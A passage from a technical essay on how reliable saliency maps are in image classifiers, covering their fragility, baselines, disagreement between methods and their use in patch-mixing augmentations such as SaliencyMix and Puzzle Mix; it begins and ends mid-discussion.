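With a = 0.51 and b = 0.8, the score is 0.52 and its derivatives with respect to a and b are 2 and 1, so the peak is at a. Lowering a to 0.49 switches off the first term. The score falls only to 0.50, but the derivatives become 0 and 1, so the peak moves to b. If a is on the dog and b is on the sofa, the peak now misses the dog, even though the change to the image is invisible.

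Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured this on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, which didn't change the predicted label. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation.

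The overlap is low but far above chance, since two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would share only about 2%. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random changes altered small areas within the maps without substantially changing their overall shape. A patch 100 pixels wide may therefore contain much the same content even if the peak has moved.

Changes designed to alter the map had much larger effects. In one photograph, the highest scores moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the picture as a truck. For a small change δ to the image, the gradient changes by approximately

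∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the score curves. In a linear classifier H is zero and the map never changes.

The number of pixels matters too. If a single unit has input w·x, with weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1, then changing each of d pixel values by ε in the worst direction changes that input by ε√d. This is 388ε for an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 colour values, and 55ε for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072. Random changes mostly cancel, so they typically change the input by only ε. These results fit the findings that designed changes did more damage than random ones and that maps of CIFAR-10 images were more stable. The peak moves when several units change by different amounts, but a change in a single unit can't move it because all that unit's derivatives grow or shrink in proportion.

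Ghorbani and colleagues point out that both maps are correct, since each measures the network's sensitivity at its own image. The instability comes from the network itself. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) supports this view. Ordinary networks give unstructured gradient maps that barely relate to the image, while networks that resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image give maps that show its structures.

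Averaging makes maps more stable, but a stable map can still peak outside the object. *Playing the Network Backward* reports the maximum sensitivity of maps on ViT-B/16, which is the largest change in a map when the image changes slightly. The table lists these values beside the hit rates.

| Map on ViT-B/16 | Maximum sensitivity | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.290 | 36.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.897 | 96.1 |
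| SmoothGrad | 0.597 | 70.6 |
| LRP-γ | 0.300 | 87.3 |
| αβ relevance propagation | 0.166 | 72.4 |

From the gradient to SmoothGrad to LRP-γ, the maps become more stable and the hit rate rises. KernelSHAP is unstable but usually hits the object, even after allowing for its tied pixels. The most stable map in the table is the αβ map, which also kept the most structure when all the weights were random. A map that depends mainly on the image will change little when the image changes little, but that stability doesn't put its peak on the labelled object.

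Gradients also level off, or saturate, as they did for pixel c in the three-pixel model. If this happens on a dog's face, the peak moves to a place where the score can still change, perhaps a paw or the carpet. Integrated Gradients corrects for this, but its hit rates on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are well below SmoothGrad's, so noise seems to cause more misses than saturation on those two networks.

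### A peak on one part of the object

A classifier needs only enough evidence to tell the classes apart. If a dog's head separates a beagle from a basset hound better than its back does, the saliency map will score the head higher. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, note that a map may highlight only a few small regions critical to the decision, and argue that a good map doesn't have to cover the whole object. This is reasonable for an explanation, but a training method that cuts out a patch needs more than the decisive region.

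A peak on the head still counts as a hit, so this bias often leaves the hit rate unchanged while making the patch worse. Suppose a dog fills a rectangle 150 pixels long and 60 high, and its head takes up the leftmost 30 pixels. A square patch 100 pixels wide, centred on the head, extends 35 pixels beyond the dog's nose. It contains 43% of the dog, which fills 39% of the patch. The same patch centred on the middle of the body would contain 67% of the dog, which would fill 60% of the patch.

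Heads, beaks and wheels are often at the edge of an object, so when the saliency peak falls on one of them, an error of half a cell in a coarse map can push the peak into the background. The same error in the middle of the body would leave the peak on the object.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that a saliency method can place its peak on the object more often while covering less of the object. On Pascal VOC, their method, which combines a fine and a coarse layer of the network, placed its peak inside the annotated box in 94.7% of photographs, compared with 89.0% for Grad-CAM. But the area scoring at least half the maximum had an intersection-over-union with the box of 26.1%, compared with 37.8% for Grad-CAM. They attribute the lower overlap to the size of the objects, which fill 44% of the picture on average, so a more diffuse map overlaps the box better. For objects that fill less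 than a tenth of the picture, their method had the highest overlap of any they tested. Focusing on one part is therefore mainly a problem for large objects. For these, a training method could use the peak to find the object and a more diffuse map to decide how much to keep.

### Classifiers that rely on the background

Wang and colleagues recount an example of a classifier that used the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. A saliency map that peaks on the snow correctly shows what this classifier relies on, but it misses the animal. Improving the saliency method would not help locate the animal, because a more accurate map would mark the snow more clearly.

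When a saliency peak misses the object, tests such as the pointing game don't show whether the map is faulty or the classifier relied on something other than the object. Li, Bai and colleagues explain that nobody knows which pixels a classifier really uses, so researchers who use these tests assume that a well-trained one relies on the object itself.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scan images from 233 patients. The model was right 93.6% of the time, but the Grad-CAM peak fell on the tumour in only 27.2% of the images. For pituitary tumours, the model was right 94.9% of the time, but the peak fell on the tumour in only 7.1% of the images.

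A saliency peak may miss the tumour because the classifier uses other information. Earlier work showed that the type of tumour in this collection can be predicted from such information, including the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice through the head. But Akter and colleagues say their results don't establish whether these features contribute to the predictions.

Their caution is justified, because a coarse map could produce the same pattern. The scans were 384 pixels wide, so the last layer of ResNet-50 had a 12 by 12 grid. In the separate brain-scan collection that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, pituitary tumours filled 1.41% of the image on average. A tumour that size would cover about two of the 144 cells, so the peak could easily miss it even if the classifier relied only on the tumour.

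A comparison of tumours of similar size gives better evidence. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' collection, gliomas covered an average of 2.5 cells of the network's last layer and meningiomas 3.0. Yet Grad-CAM's peak hit 9.4% of the gliomas and 46.9% of the meningiomas, and the researchers' finer maps hit 23.6% and 75.1%. The classifier recognised both types about equally well.

They suggest that the difference comes from where the evidence is. Meningiomas have sharp edges, so most of the useful evidence is inside the outline that doctors draw. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside that outline, and a classifier may use that swelling as evidence. The explanation is plausible, but the maps alone can't confirm it. A direct test would be to hide the annotated tumour and check whether the classifier still gives the right answer.

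This cause of misses can reinforce itself when saliency maps guide training. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies partly by snow, and its attribution maps are used to choose the patches for the next round of training. Those patches will contain snow with the label "husky", which strengthens the association between the two in the next classifier's training data. Image-only saliency may also lead to the wrong patch, but it doesn't pass on a particular classifier's biases.

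### Location and faithfulness

A saliency map can accurately show what a classifier relied on and still miss the labelled object. In the tests on AI-edited photographs, the edge map and the centre blob had the opposite problem, locating the object without showing what the classifier relied on. If a classifier relies on the snow around a husky, an auditor needs the map to peak on the snow. For a training method meant to keep the husky in the patch, the same peak is an error because the map has to locate the husky.

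Making a map cover the object better can make it worse at finding the pixels the classifier depends on, even when the classifier stays the same. *Playing the Network Backward* tuned a version of relevance propagation to match the outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs. On ViT-B/16, an average of 71.1% of the map's total score then fell on the object, compared with 64.4% for AttnLRP. But AttnLRP was better at finding the pixels the classifier depended on. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels, the average class score was 6.43 for AttnLRP and 7.48 for the tuned map (lower is better). They warn that concentrating a map on the object can remove evidence that the network used.

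Akter and colleagues examined a training method that changes the classifier instead of the map. It adds a term to the loss that rewards the classifier when, for example, the Grad-CAM map of a flipped scan matches the flipped map of the original scan. The method uses no tumour outlines. Their results below are averaged over five splits of the patients.

| | Ordinary training | With consistent maps |
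|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| Hit rate (%) | 27.2 | 36.0 |
| Share of the map's score on the tumour (%) | 11.2 | 18.0 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last three rows measure faithfulness. Insertion adds the highest-scoring pixels back to a baseline image and tracks how quickly the class probability rises. Deletion alters those pixels and tracks how quickly the probability falls. Region removal removes whole areas in order of average score. One measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same, so although the peaks moved closer to the tumours, there is no consistent evidence that the maps became more faithful. The experiment used one collection of scans and one random seed, and the results varied with how the patients were divided, so it doesn't show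 how common this result is.

Measures of faithfulness remove pixels, which produces images unlike any in the training data. Li, Bai and colleagues warn that the classifier's output may then change sharply even when the removed pixels mattered little. This is a serious problem for an auditor, but a training method can largely avoid it by comparing saliency peaks directly with a small set of object outlines.

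### Several objects and one label

When a photograph shows an ox, a barn and a fence, a map computed from the image alone can't reflect which one the label names. In Elazary and Itti's LabelMe photographs, the peak fell on one of about three outlined objects 43% of the time. If each photograph had a single label, chosen without regard to prominence, the peak would hit the labelled object only about 14% of the time. People tend to name prominent things, so the true figure would probably be higher, but it couldn't exceed 43%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* showed that prominence is an imperfect guide to the labelled object in ImageNet too.

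Attribution maps can separate the ox from the barn, but not all of them do. Attention rollout and Eigen-CAM give the same map for every class, and guided backpropagation nearly does. Other methods depend on which number they explain. Because a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, evidence for "barn" lowers the probability of "ox". If these are the only two classes, the derivative of the ox probability with respect to a pixel x is

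∂p_ox/∂x = p_ox × p_barn × (∂S_ox/∂x − ∂S_barn/∂x)

Suppose brightening a pixel on the ox raises the ox score at a rate of 2, and brightening a pixel on the barn raises the barn score at a rate of 3, with no other effects. A gradient map of the ox score assigns 2 to the ox pixel and 0 to the barn pixel, so it peaks on the ox. A gradient map of the ox probability assigns them values in the ratio 2 to −3, so it peaks on the barn if the method drops the signs. A training method that uses gradient maps should therefore compute them from the labelled class's score before it is converted to a probability.

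A training method should also compute its saliency maps for the labelled class rather than the class the classifier predicts. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues computed maps for the predicted class on 1,500 Pascal VOC photographs, but excluded 99 that had no annotated box for that class. Grad-CAM's hit rate on the remaining 1,401 was 89.0%. Counting the 99 as misses would lower it to 83.1%, which is closer to what a training method would get if it relied on predictions.

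Computing the saliency map for the labelled class doesn't always put the peak on the object. If the classifier responds only to the barn in an image labelled "ox", the map for "ox" has little evidence to highlight. Having several objects of the labelled class in an image is less of a problem for the pointing game, which counts a peak on any of them as a hit, but a patch cut around one sheep still leaves out the rest of the flock.

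### Blank, tied and coarse maps

Sometimes a map has no meaningful peak. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the whole map is blank if every cell counts against the labelled class. This can happen when the classifier fails to recognise the object, which is likely early in training. Software may still return a position for the peak. NumPy's argmax, for example, returns the first of several equal values, which in a blank map is the top left corner. A training method that doesn't check for blank maps will cut some patches from that corner of the picture.

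A sign error in the calculation can leave a saliency map blank or make it highlight the wrong regions. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tried weighting the feature maps by the main pattern in their gradients, which they found with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. This calculation doesn't determine the pattern's sign, so it can return the pattern with all its signs reversed. It did so for every brain scan and for 90.7% of the Pascal VOC photographs. Setting negative values to zero then removed the regions that supported the class and kept the rest.

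The uncorrected maps were blank for 85 VOC photographs and one scan. For the remaining images, the hit rate was 31.2% on VOC and 0.9% on the scans. Correcting the sign raised the hit rate to 90.5% on VOC and 22.2% on the scans.

Ties, such as those in KernelSHAP's maps, cause a similar but smaller problem. The most extreme tie comes from a layer that outputs a single value for the whole image, because its map is constant after enlargement. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues exclude such layers. A blank or constant map gives a training method no location prior, so the method might as well choose the patch at random.

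A map can also have a clear peak but be too coarse to place it on a small object. If the object fills a fraction ρ of the picture and the layer's grid has N cells, the object covers about

n = ρN

cells. The margin of two cells in each direction that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend corresponds to n = 4. Pituitary tumours covered 0.9 of a cell on the 8 by 8 grid of the last layer, and Grad-CAM's peak hit only 1.3% of them.

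The hit rate of the researchers' own method on these tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7% when they combined the last layer with an earlier one that has a 30 by 30 grid. On Pascal VOC, adding a finer layer raised the hit rate by 21.4 percentage points for objects that fill less than 5% of the picture, and by only 1.0 point for those that fill more than 35%. But when the researchers combined layers using one weight for each whole feature map, as Grad-CAM does, the hit rate on the brain scans fell from 20.5% to 18.7%.

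Someone designing a training method can use the formula to check whether the grid is fine enough before computing any maps. An object that fills 5% of the picture covers about 2.5 cells of a 7 by 7 grid, which is too few, but almost 10 cells of a 14 by 14 grid.

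## How much the choice of saliency method and settings changes the map

Computing a saliency map requires choosing a method, and often a baseline image, a network layer, a rule for negative scores and a way to smooth and enlarge the result. Each choice can move the map's peak, even when the photograph and the classifier stay the same. If a training method cuts its patches around the peak, these choices affect which part of the photograph it keeps.

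### Shifting the pixel values

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) changed only the numbers used to represent the pixels. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel value, so black became −1 and white became 0.

A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b. Adding a constant m to the image changes this by w·m, so the second network uses the bias b − w·m instead of b, which cancels the change. The two networks are otherwise identical, so they give the same predictions and gradients for every digit.

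The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. This method multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, so pixels with value 0 score zero. In the original encoding, those are the black pixels, so the map must peak on the white digit. After the shift, the white pixels have value 0, so a map of absolute scores must peak on the background, although the network recognises the digit exactly as before.

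Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on its baseline. With a baseline of all zeros, the maps differed because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. With the darkest value in the data as the baseline, the maps were the same because the baseline shifted along with the image. But this second baseline failed when a checkerboard pattern, rather than a single number, was added to every image. The network again cancelled the change exactly, yet the checkerboard appeared in the map. SmoothGrad didn't help because averaging over noisy copies of the image keeps any fault in the underlying method.

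With gradient times input, one can even choose the map in advance. If g is the gradient and s is the desired map, adding the shift m = s/g − x to the image x produces s wherever g isn't zero. Kindermans and colleagues built such a shift from a drawing of a cat.

That network was contrived, but ordinary preprocessing also shifts pixel values. Many ImageNet classifiers receive images with the average colour subtracted, so zero represents the average colour rather than black. Gradient times input can then highlight a black cat, but not a cat of exactly the average colour. Passing the test doesn't make a map a good location prior. The plain gradient passes, but on ViT-B/16 its peak missed the object in almost two thirds of the ImageNet photographs.

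### The baseline and the sign

The three-pixel classifier from the earlier example shows how far changing the baseline can move the map's peak. Its score is max(0, 2a + b − 1) + 2.5 × min(1, c), and the image has a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2. The table gives the Integrated Gradients values for three uniform baselines, where a pixel value of 3 is white.

| Baseline | a | b | c | Peak, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
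| Black (0) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | c |
| Dark grey (1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | b |
| White (3) | −4 | 0 | 0 | a |

All three rows are correct. Each divides up the difference between the image's score and the score of its own baseline, which is 6.5 for black, 2 for grey and −4 for white. A white baseline would hide a white bird, just as a black one hides black objects.

The last row also shows that the location of the peak depends on how the method treats signs. The −4 means that the score is lower because pixel a is darker than white. If the method keeps the signs, a has the lowest value instead of the highest, and b and c tie for the peak.

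Colour adds a similar choice, because each pixel has three derivatives to combine into one score. Suppose the derivatives are 3, −3 and 0 for a pixel on the sofa, and 2, 2 and 2 for a pixel on the dog. Taking the largest absolute value, as the plain gradient usually does, gives 3 for the sofa and 2 for the dog. Adding the derivatives gives 0 for the sofa and 6 for the dog. The sum measures the effect of brightening all three colours together.

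### Layers, enlargement and smoothing

For Grad-CAM and related methods, the choice of layer can matter even near the end of the network. *CASE* (2025) reports that map quality for DenseNet, an image classifier, depends on whether the maps come from the last convolutional layer or the normalisation layer at the end of the network. It also measures how much the map for a classifier's first-choice class overlaps the map for its second choice. On VGG, most of the saliency methods it tested gave overlaps above 50% whatever the class. If the maps for "ox" and "barn" mostly cover the same area, knowing the label adds little information.

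Enlarging the grid can then move the peak by several pixels. If the top left cell of a 7 by 7 grid has the highest value and the image is 224 pixels wide, smooth interpolation normally puts the peak at the centre of that cell, about 16 pixels from the top and left edges. Some programs instead line up the outer cells with the corners of the image, which puts the peak in the very corner. Copying each value into a block of 32 by 32 pixels leaves 1,024 pixels tied for the highest value, and software that returns the first of them also picks the corner. A shift of 16 pixels can take the patch's centre off a small bird, though it hardly matters for a large dog.

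Smoothing often has a larger effect, and it can change which settings look best. *Playing the Network Backward* reports results on ViT-B/16 for two versions of its relevance-propagation method, one tuned to locate objects and the other to find the pixels the classifier relies on. The map's peak fell on the object in 82.5% of photographs for the first version and 77.0% for the second. Averaging the maps over cells of 16 by 16 pixels raised these rates to 88.8% and 89.9%, which eliminated the advantage of tuning for location.

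### One setting on three networks

The same paper varied the settings of this method one at a time. The setting with the clearest effect is the temperature τ, which controls how sharply each unit favours the inputs that contributed most to it. The method handles positive and negative contributions separately. Within each group, an input that contributed an amount c receives a share proportional to

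c^(1/τ)

If two inputs contributed 3 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them 75% and 25% of the relevance, while a temperature of 0.4 gives them 94% and 6%. This happens at every layer, so a low temperature concentrates the map on the strongest routes through the network.

The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs in which the saliency peak fell on the object. For each network, the researchers kept the other settings at the values they had chosen for locating objects.

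| Temperature | ViT-B/16 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81.6 | 73.6 | 76.1 |
| 0.4 | 82.5 | 65.7 | 75.8 |
| 0.5 | 83.0 | 65.3 | 74.0 |
| 0.6 | 82.7 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 0.7 | 77.7 | 67.1 | 74.5 |
| 0.8 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 76.1 |
| 0.9 | 68.3 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.0 | 62.8 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

On ViT-B/16, raising the temperature from the selected value of 0.4 to 1 lowers the hit rate from 82.5% to 62.8%, a larger drop than switching from LRP-γ to SmoothGrad causes on the same network. A temperature of 0.5 would be the best choice for ViT-B/16 but almost the worst for VGG-16, where the middle temperatures do worst. On ResNet-50, the temperature changes the hit rate by less than four percentage points.

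The settings also interact. With a temperature of 1 and every other setting at its default, the hit rate on ViT-B/16 is 72.4%, about ten percentage points higher than in the last row. Part of the drop in the table is therefore due to the other settings, which the researchers chose to work with a low temperature.

Another setting reduces attention to image patches whose attention scores are sensitive to noise. Turning it off lowered the hit rate on ViT-B/16 only from 82.5% to 81.8%, but making it five times as strong lowered the rate to 54.3%. Someone without object outlines could not notice such a loss directly.

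### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who use attribution methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought scores from different methods weren't directly comparable, and instead compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs.

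The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

They then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four real-world datasets and eight models, ranging from logistic regression to image networks such as ResNet. The methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the results as median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable.

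Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

These measures don't directly measure how similar the resulting patches are. For a saliency peak, k is 1, so two peaks three pixels apart on the same dog count as complete disagreement, although the patches around them would be nearly identical. Two maps can also rank almost all of an image's pixels in the same order and still peak on different objects. The distance between the peaks, or the overlap of the resulting patches, would be a better measure for a training method.

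*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they use the same baseline, alter the image in the same way and define what they measure in the same way. A gradient map measures sensitivity and KernelSHAP measures contribution, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. This is a good defence of the methods as explanations, but it doesn't help someone who needs a location prior, because the patch can only go in one place.

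*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.96 between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The plain gradient had little or no positive correlation with either, and in one case its correlation with Integrated Gradients was −0.35. The two methods that agreed both multiply gradients by input values, so their agreement may come from this shared formula, and they can also share its faults. The data came from brain scans, so the exact figures may not apply to photographs.

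Changing the network can matter as much as changing the method. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared networks that predict people's judgements of whether images are authentic. On average, Grad-CAM maps of the same image had low to moderate rank correlations between networks with different architectures and much higher ones between networks with the same architecture. Only some images gave similar maps on every architecture. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) concludes that stability depends on the combination of network and method, and the ImageNet hit rates also support this.

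### Ranking classifiers by their maps

People also use saliency maps to compare classifiers, for example to find which one attends most closely to the right part of an image. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the result of such a comparison depends on the saliency method. Its six models first predict named features, such as parts of an object, and then choose a class using only those predictions. For each feature, the paper computed the energy score, here the share of the map's positive score that falls inside the annotated region.

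They did this with Grad-CAM, gradient times input and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. They then ranked the six models by score and calculated the correlations between the rankings. CUB is a collection of bird photographs, and the other two collections have outlines of object parts.

| Methods compared | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
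| Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM and gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.37 |
| Guided Grad-CAM and gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.26 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

In each column, the two methods that share Grad-CAM have the highest correlation. On Pascal-Part, the model that came last under Grad-CAM came first under gradient times input.

These correlations are imprecise because they compare rankings of only six models. The correlation between two random rankings of six has a standard deviation of 0.45, so an average of 0.16 or 0.10 is compatible with a moderate relationship or none. Some models were also nearly tied. On Pascal-Part, all six scores under gradient times input were between 0.048 and 0.059, so tiny differences could reorder them.

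On CUB, location scores ranged from 0.260 to 0.403 with Grad-CAM and from 0.525 to 0.684 with Guided Grad-CAM. The worst model under Guided Grad-CAM therefore scored higher than the best model under Grad-CAM, so a location score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

### Four image-only detectors

Image-only maps don't depend on a classifier, but someone still has to choose a detector. Uddin and colleagues tried four in SaliencyMix: the spectral residual, the frequency-tuned method, Montabone and Soto's method and the trained network BASNet. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, averaging the results over five runs, and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet for 100 epochs, averaging over three.

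Montabone and Soto's method gave the best classification results on both datasets, so the researchers adopted it. They plot the results but don't state the size of the differences in the text. The experiment measured only the trained classifier's performance, not how often each detector's peak fell on the labelled object. Montabone and Soto's method may have done best because it found the object more often, or because it chose more varied patches.

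The result may not carry over to full-size photographs either. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so BASNet processed copies enlarged sevenfold in each direction. These are much blurrier than the photographs it normally processes, which could put it at a disadvantage.

### Combining several maps

If methods make different mistakes, combining their maps might cancel some of the mistakes. Suppose one map scores the dog 0.8, the sofa 1 and the lamp 0.1, while another scores them 0.8, 0.1 and 1. Neither map peaks on the dog, but their average does, with 0.8 for the dog and 0.55 for each of the others.

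Saliency maps need a common scale before averaging, or the map with the larger numbers will dominate. Dividing each map by its highest score can shrink the rest of the map towards zero if that score belongs to a single noisy pixel. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that the maps share, such as a peak on the snow behind a husky.

Good evidence supports averaging maps from a single method. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps, had a far higher hit rate than the plain gradient on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. *Playing the Network Backward* also averaged its maps over 50 transformed copies of each image. On ViT-B/16, this raised the hit rate from 82.5% to 84.6%, and the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that lay on the object from 78.8% to 84.2%. The second gain is more useful for cutting patches, but averaging over 50 copies takes roughly 50 times as much computation.

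There is much less evidence about combining different methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, builds agreement maps that keep a pixel only if two methods both score it well above their own averages. A setting k controls how far above average the scores must be. As k rises, the map shrinks from large areas to only the pixels that both methods score strongly, and it could end up empty. The paper uses these maps to show where the methods agree, but agreement doesn't establish that the shared regions contain the labelled object more often than either map's peak does.

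Agreement can also come from how a network was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so developers can adjust how much the methods disagree. A network trained this way could produce matching maps that all peak on the background.

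## Choosing patches by saliency when images are mixed

A mixing method that uses a saliency map needs rules for cutting a patch, placing it and dividing the label between the two classes. SaliencyMix, from Uddin and colleagues, has the simplest rules, because it changes only where CutMix cuts its patch. Other methods use several regions, an optimised mask or a blend of every pixel instead of a single peak, and a misplaced peak affects each method differently.

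### SaliencyMix step by step

SaliencyMix takes a source image and a target image at random, then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute an image-only saliency map of the source image.
2. Find the saliency peak.
3. Draw a number λ uniformly between 0 and 1. As in CutMix, the patch should cover a fraction 1 − λ of the image.
4. Centre the patch on the peak if possible. Otherwise, choose a patch that still contains the peak.
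5. Copy the patch to the same place in the target image.
6. Mix the target and source labels in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, as in CutMix.

The map comes from Montabone and Soto's method. The released code and OpenMixup, a collection of mixing methods, both use the version in OpenCV, an image-processing library. According to the documentation for a Go version on pkg.go.dev, the detector compares each pixel with the average of its surroundings at several scales. The map therefore peaks where local contrast is strong, regardless of the label.

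Uddin and colleagues also tried pasting the patch in other places. Pasting it over the target's saliency peak hides the most important part of the image, while pasting it over the least salient spot may leave the target's object fully visible. They chose the corresponding position because the patch then only sometimes covers the object, and because this method needs a saliency map of only one image.

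In a dataset of centred objects, a patch pasted at the corresponding position often covers the target's object. Suppose the source's saliency peak and the target's object are both at the centre of 224 by 224 pixel images, and the object fits inside a 112-pixel square. A 112-pixel square patch centred on the peak then hides the object completely, but the target's class still gets 75% of the label.

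### Patches at the edge of the image

Now suppose the peak is at (200, 40), 200 pixels from the left edge and 40 from the top. If λ is 0.75, the patch should be 112 pixels wide and high. Centred on the peak, it would run from column 144 to column 256 and from row −16 to row 96, so 32 columns and 16 rows would fall outside the image. We can either shift the whole patch inwards or clip the parts that hang over the edge.

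| | Columns | Rows | Patch size | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 112 to 224 | 0 to 112 | 112 by 112 | 25% |
| Clipped | 144 to 224 | 0 to 96 | 80 by 96 | 15% |

The paper's description allows either choice, but the code Uddin and colleagues released clips the patch. CutMix also clips, then resets λ to match the remaining area. The ImageNet version of the SaliencyMix code builds on CutMix's code. If it also resets λ, a patch that covers 15% of the image gives the source's class 15% of the label. Without the reset, the class would get 25%.

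Clipping works better for small objects. For example, a 40-by-40-pixel bird centred on the peak fills 21% of the clipped patch but 13% of the shifted one. Shifting is better for a horse whose head is at the peak and whose body extends to the left, because it adds 32 columns of pixels showing the horse.

Clipping also limits the harm from a blank map. If the software returns the top left corner as the peak, clipping leaves a patch of 56 by 56 pixels, or 6% of the image, while shifting would take 25% of the image from that corner.

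### When SaliencyMix's peak misses

Uddin and colleagues write that their rule "ensures that the patch is selected from the object region", but they never measure how often the patch comes from the object. Their closest evidence is that patches around the least salient pixel led to much higher classification errors than patches around the most salient one. This suggests that the most salient parts of an image carry more information about the class than the least salient parts.

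SaliencyMix can do worse than CutMix on the same photograph when the saliency peak lies outside the labelled object. Suppose a photograph labelled "deer" has a road sign at column 200, row 40, where the map peaks, and a deer between columns 20 and 90 and rows 120 and 200. A 112-pixel CutMix patch with a random centre overlaps the rectangle around the deer about 47% of the time, while a SaliencyMix patch of that size never does. If patches are clipped at the image border, the SaliencyMix patch reaches the deer only when its width before clipping exceeds 220 pixels, which happens in about 3.5% of draws.

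The saliency map doesn't change during training, so the photograph contributes a patch of road sign labelled "deer" almost every time it is the source. Only an earlier random crop that removes the sign, or changes the map enough to move the peak, can prevent this.

### Several cells instead of one peak

*Attentive CutMix* (2020) uses a separate, already trained classifier. According to *Survey* (2021), a review of methods that mix or delete parts of images, Attentive CutMix divides the source image into a grid, selects the six cells with the strongest activations, and pastes them into the same positions in the target image. The two images' labels are mixed in proportion to the number of pixels from each.

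On a 7 by 7 grid, six cells cover 12% of the picture, so the source image's class gets 12% of the label whether the cells show a whole bird or a small part of a horse.

One wrong cell does less damage here than a wrong peak does in SaliencyMix. If two of the six cells contain a lamp, the other four may still show the cat. But strong activations can come from any object the network recognises, so several of the chosen cells can show a barn in a photograph labelled "ox". Small objects are difficult even when the map is right, because if a bird fits inside one cell, the other five must show something else.

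The method also needs a suitable trained classifier before training begins, which *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) counts as a disadvantage.

### Puzzle Mix and Co-Mixup

SaliencyMix and Attentive CutMix do not account for what the patch covers up. *Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) uses saliency maps of both images and searches for the arrangement that keeps the most saliency visible. It computes each pixel's saliency from input gradients, as the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives for the three colour channels.

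Puzzle Mix first averages each map over square regions, whose size varies at random from batch to batch. It then builds the mixed image and its label from a mask z:

x = (1 − z) ⊙ Π₀ᵀx₀ + z ⊙ Π₁ᵀx₁

y = (1 − λ)y₀ + λy₁, where λ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ

Here n is the number of regions. Region i shows only the first image when zᵢ is 0, only the second when zᵢ is 1, and a blend of the two for values in between. The matrices Π₀ and Π₁ rearrange each image's regions. The average of the mask determines the label, so the label depends on the area each image covers and not on the saliency of what is visible.

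If s(x) is an image's saliency map, scaled to add up to 1, the search tries to maximise

‖(1 − z) ⊙ Π₀ᵀs(x₀)‖₁ + ‖z ⊙ Π₁ᵀs(x₁)‖₁ − penalties

The two terms add up the visible saliency of each image. The penalties discourage a patchy mask, abrupt visual changes between neighbouring regions and long moves. Another penalty keeps the mask near a randomly drawn mixing ratio, since the search might otherwise give one image most of the space. Puzzle Mix first finds the mask with both images in their original positions, then finds the moves. It stops after one round to save computation.

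For example, take a dog image and a cat image divided into four regions, and ignore all penalties except the one for moving.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
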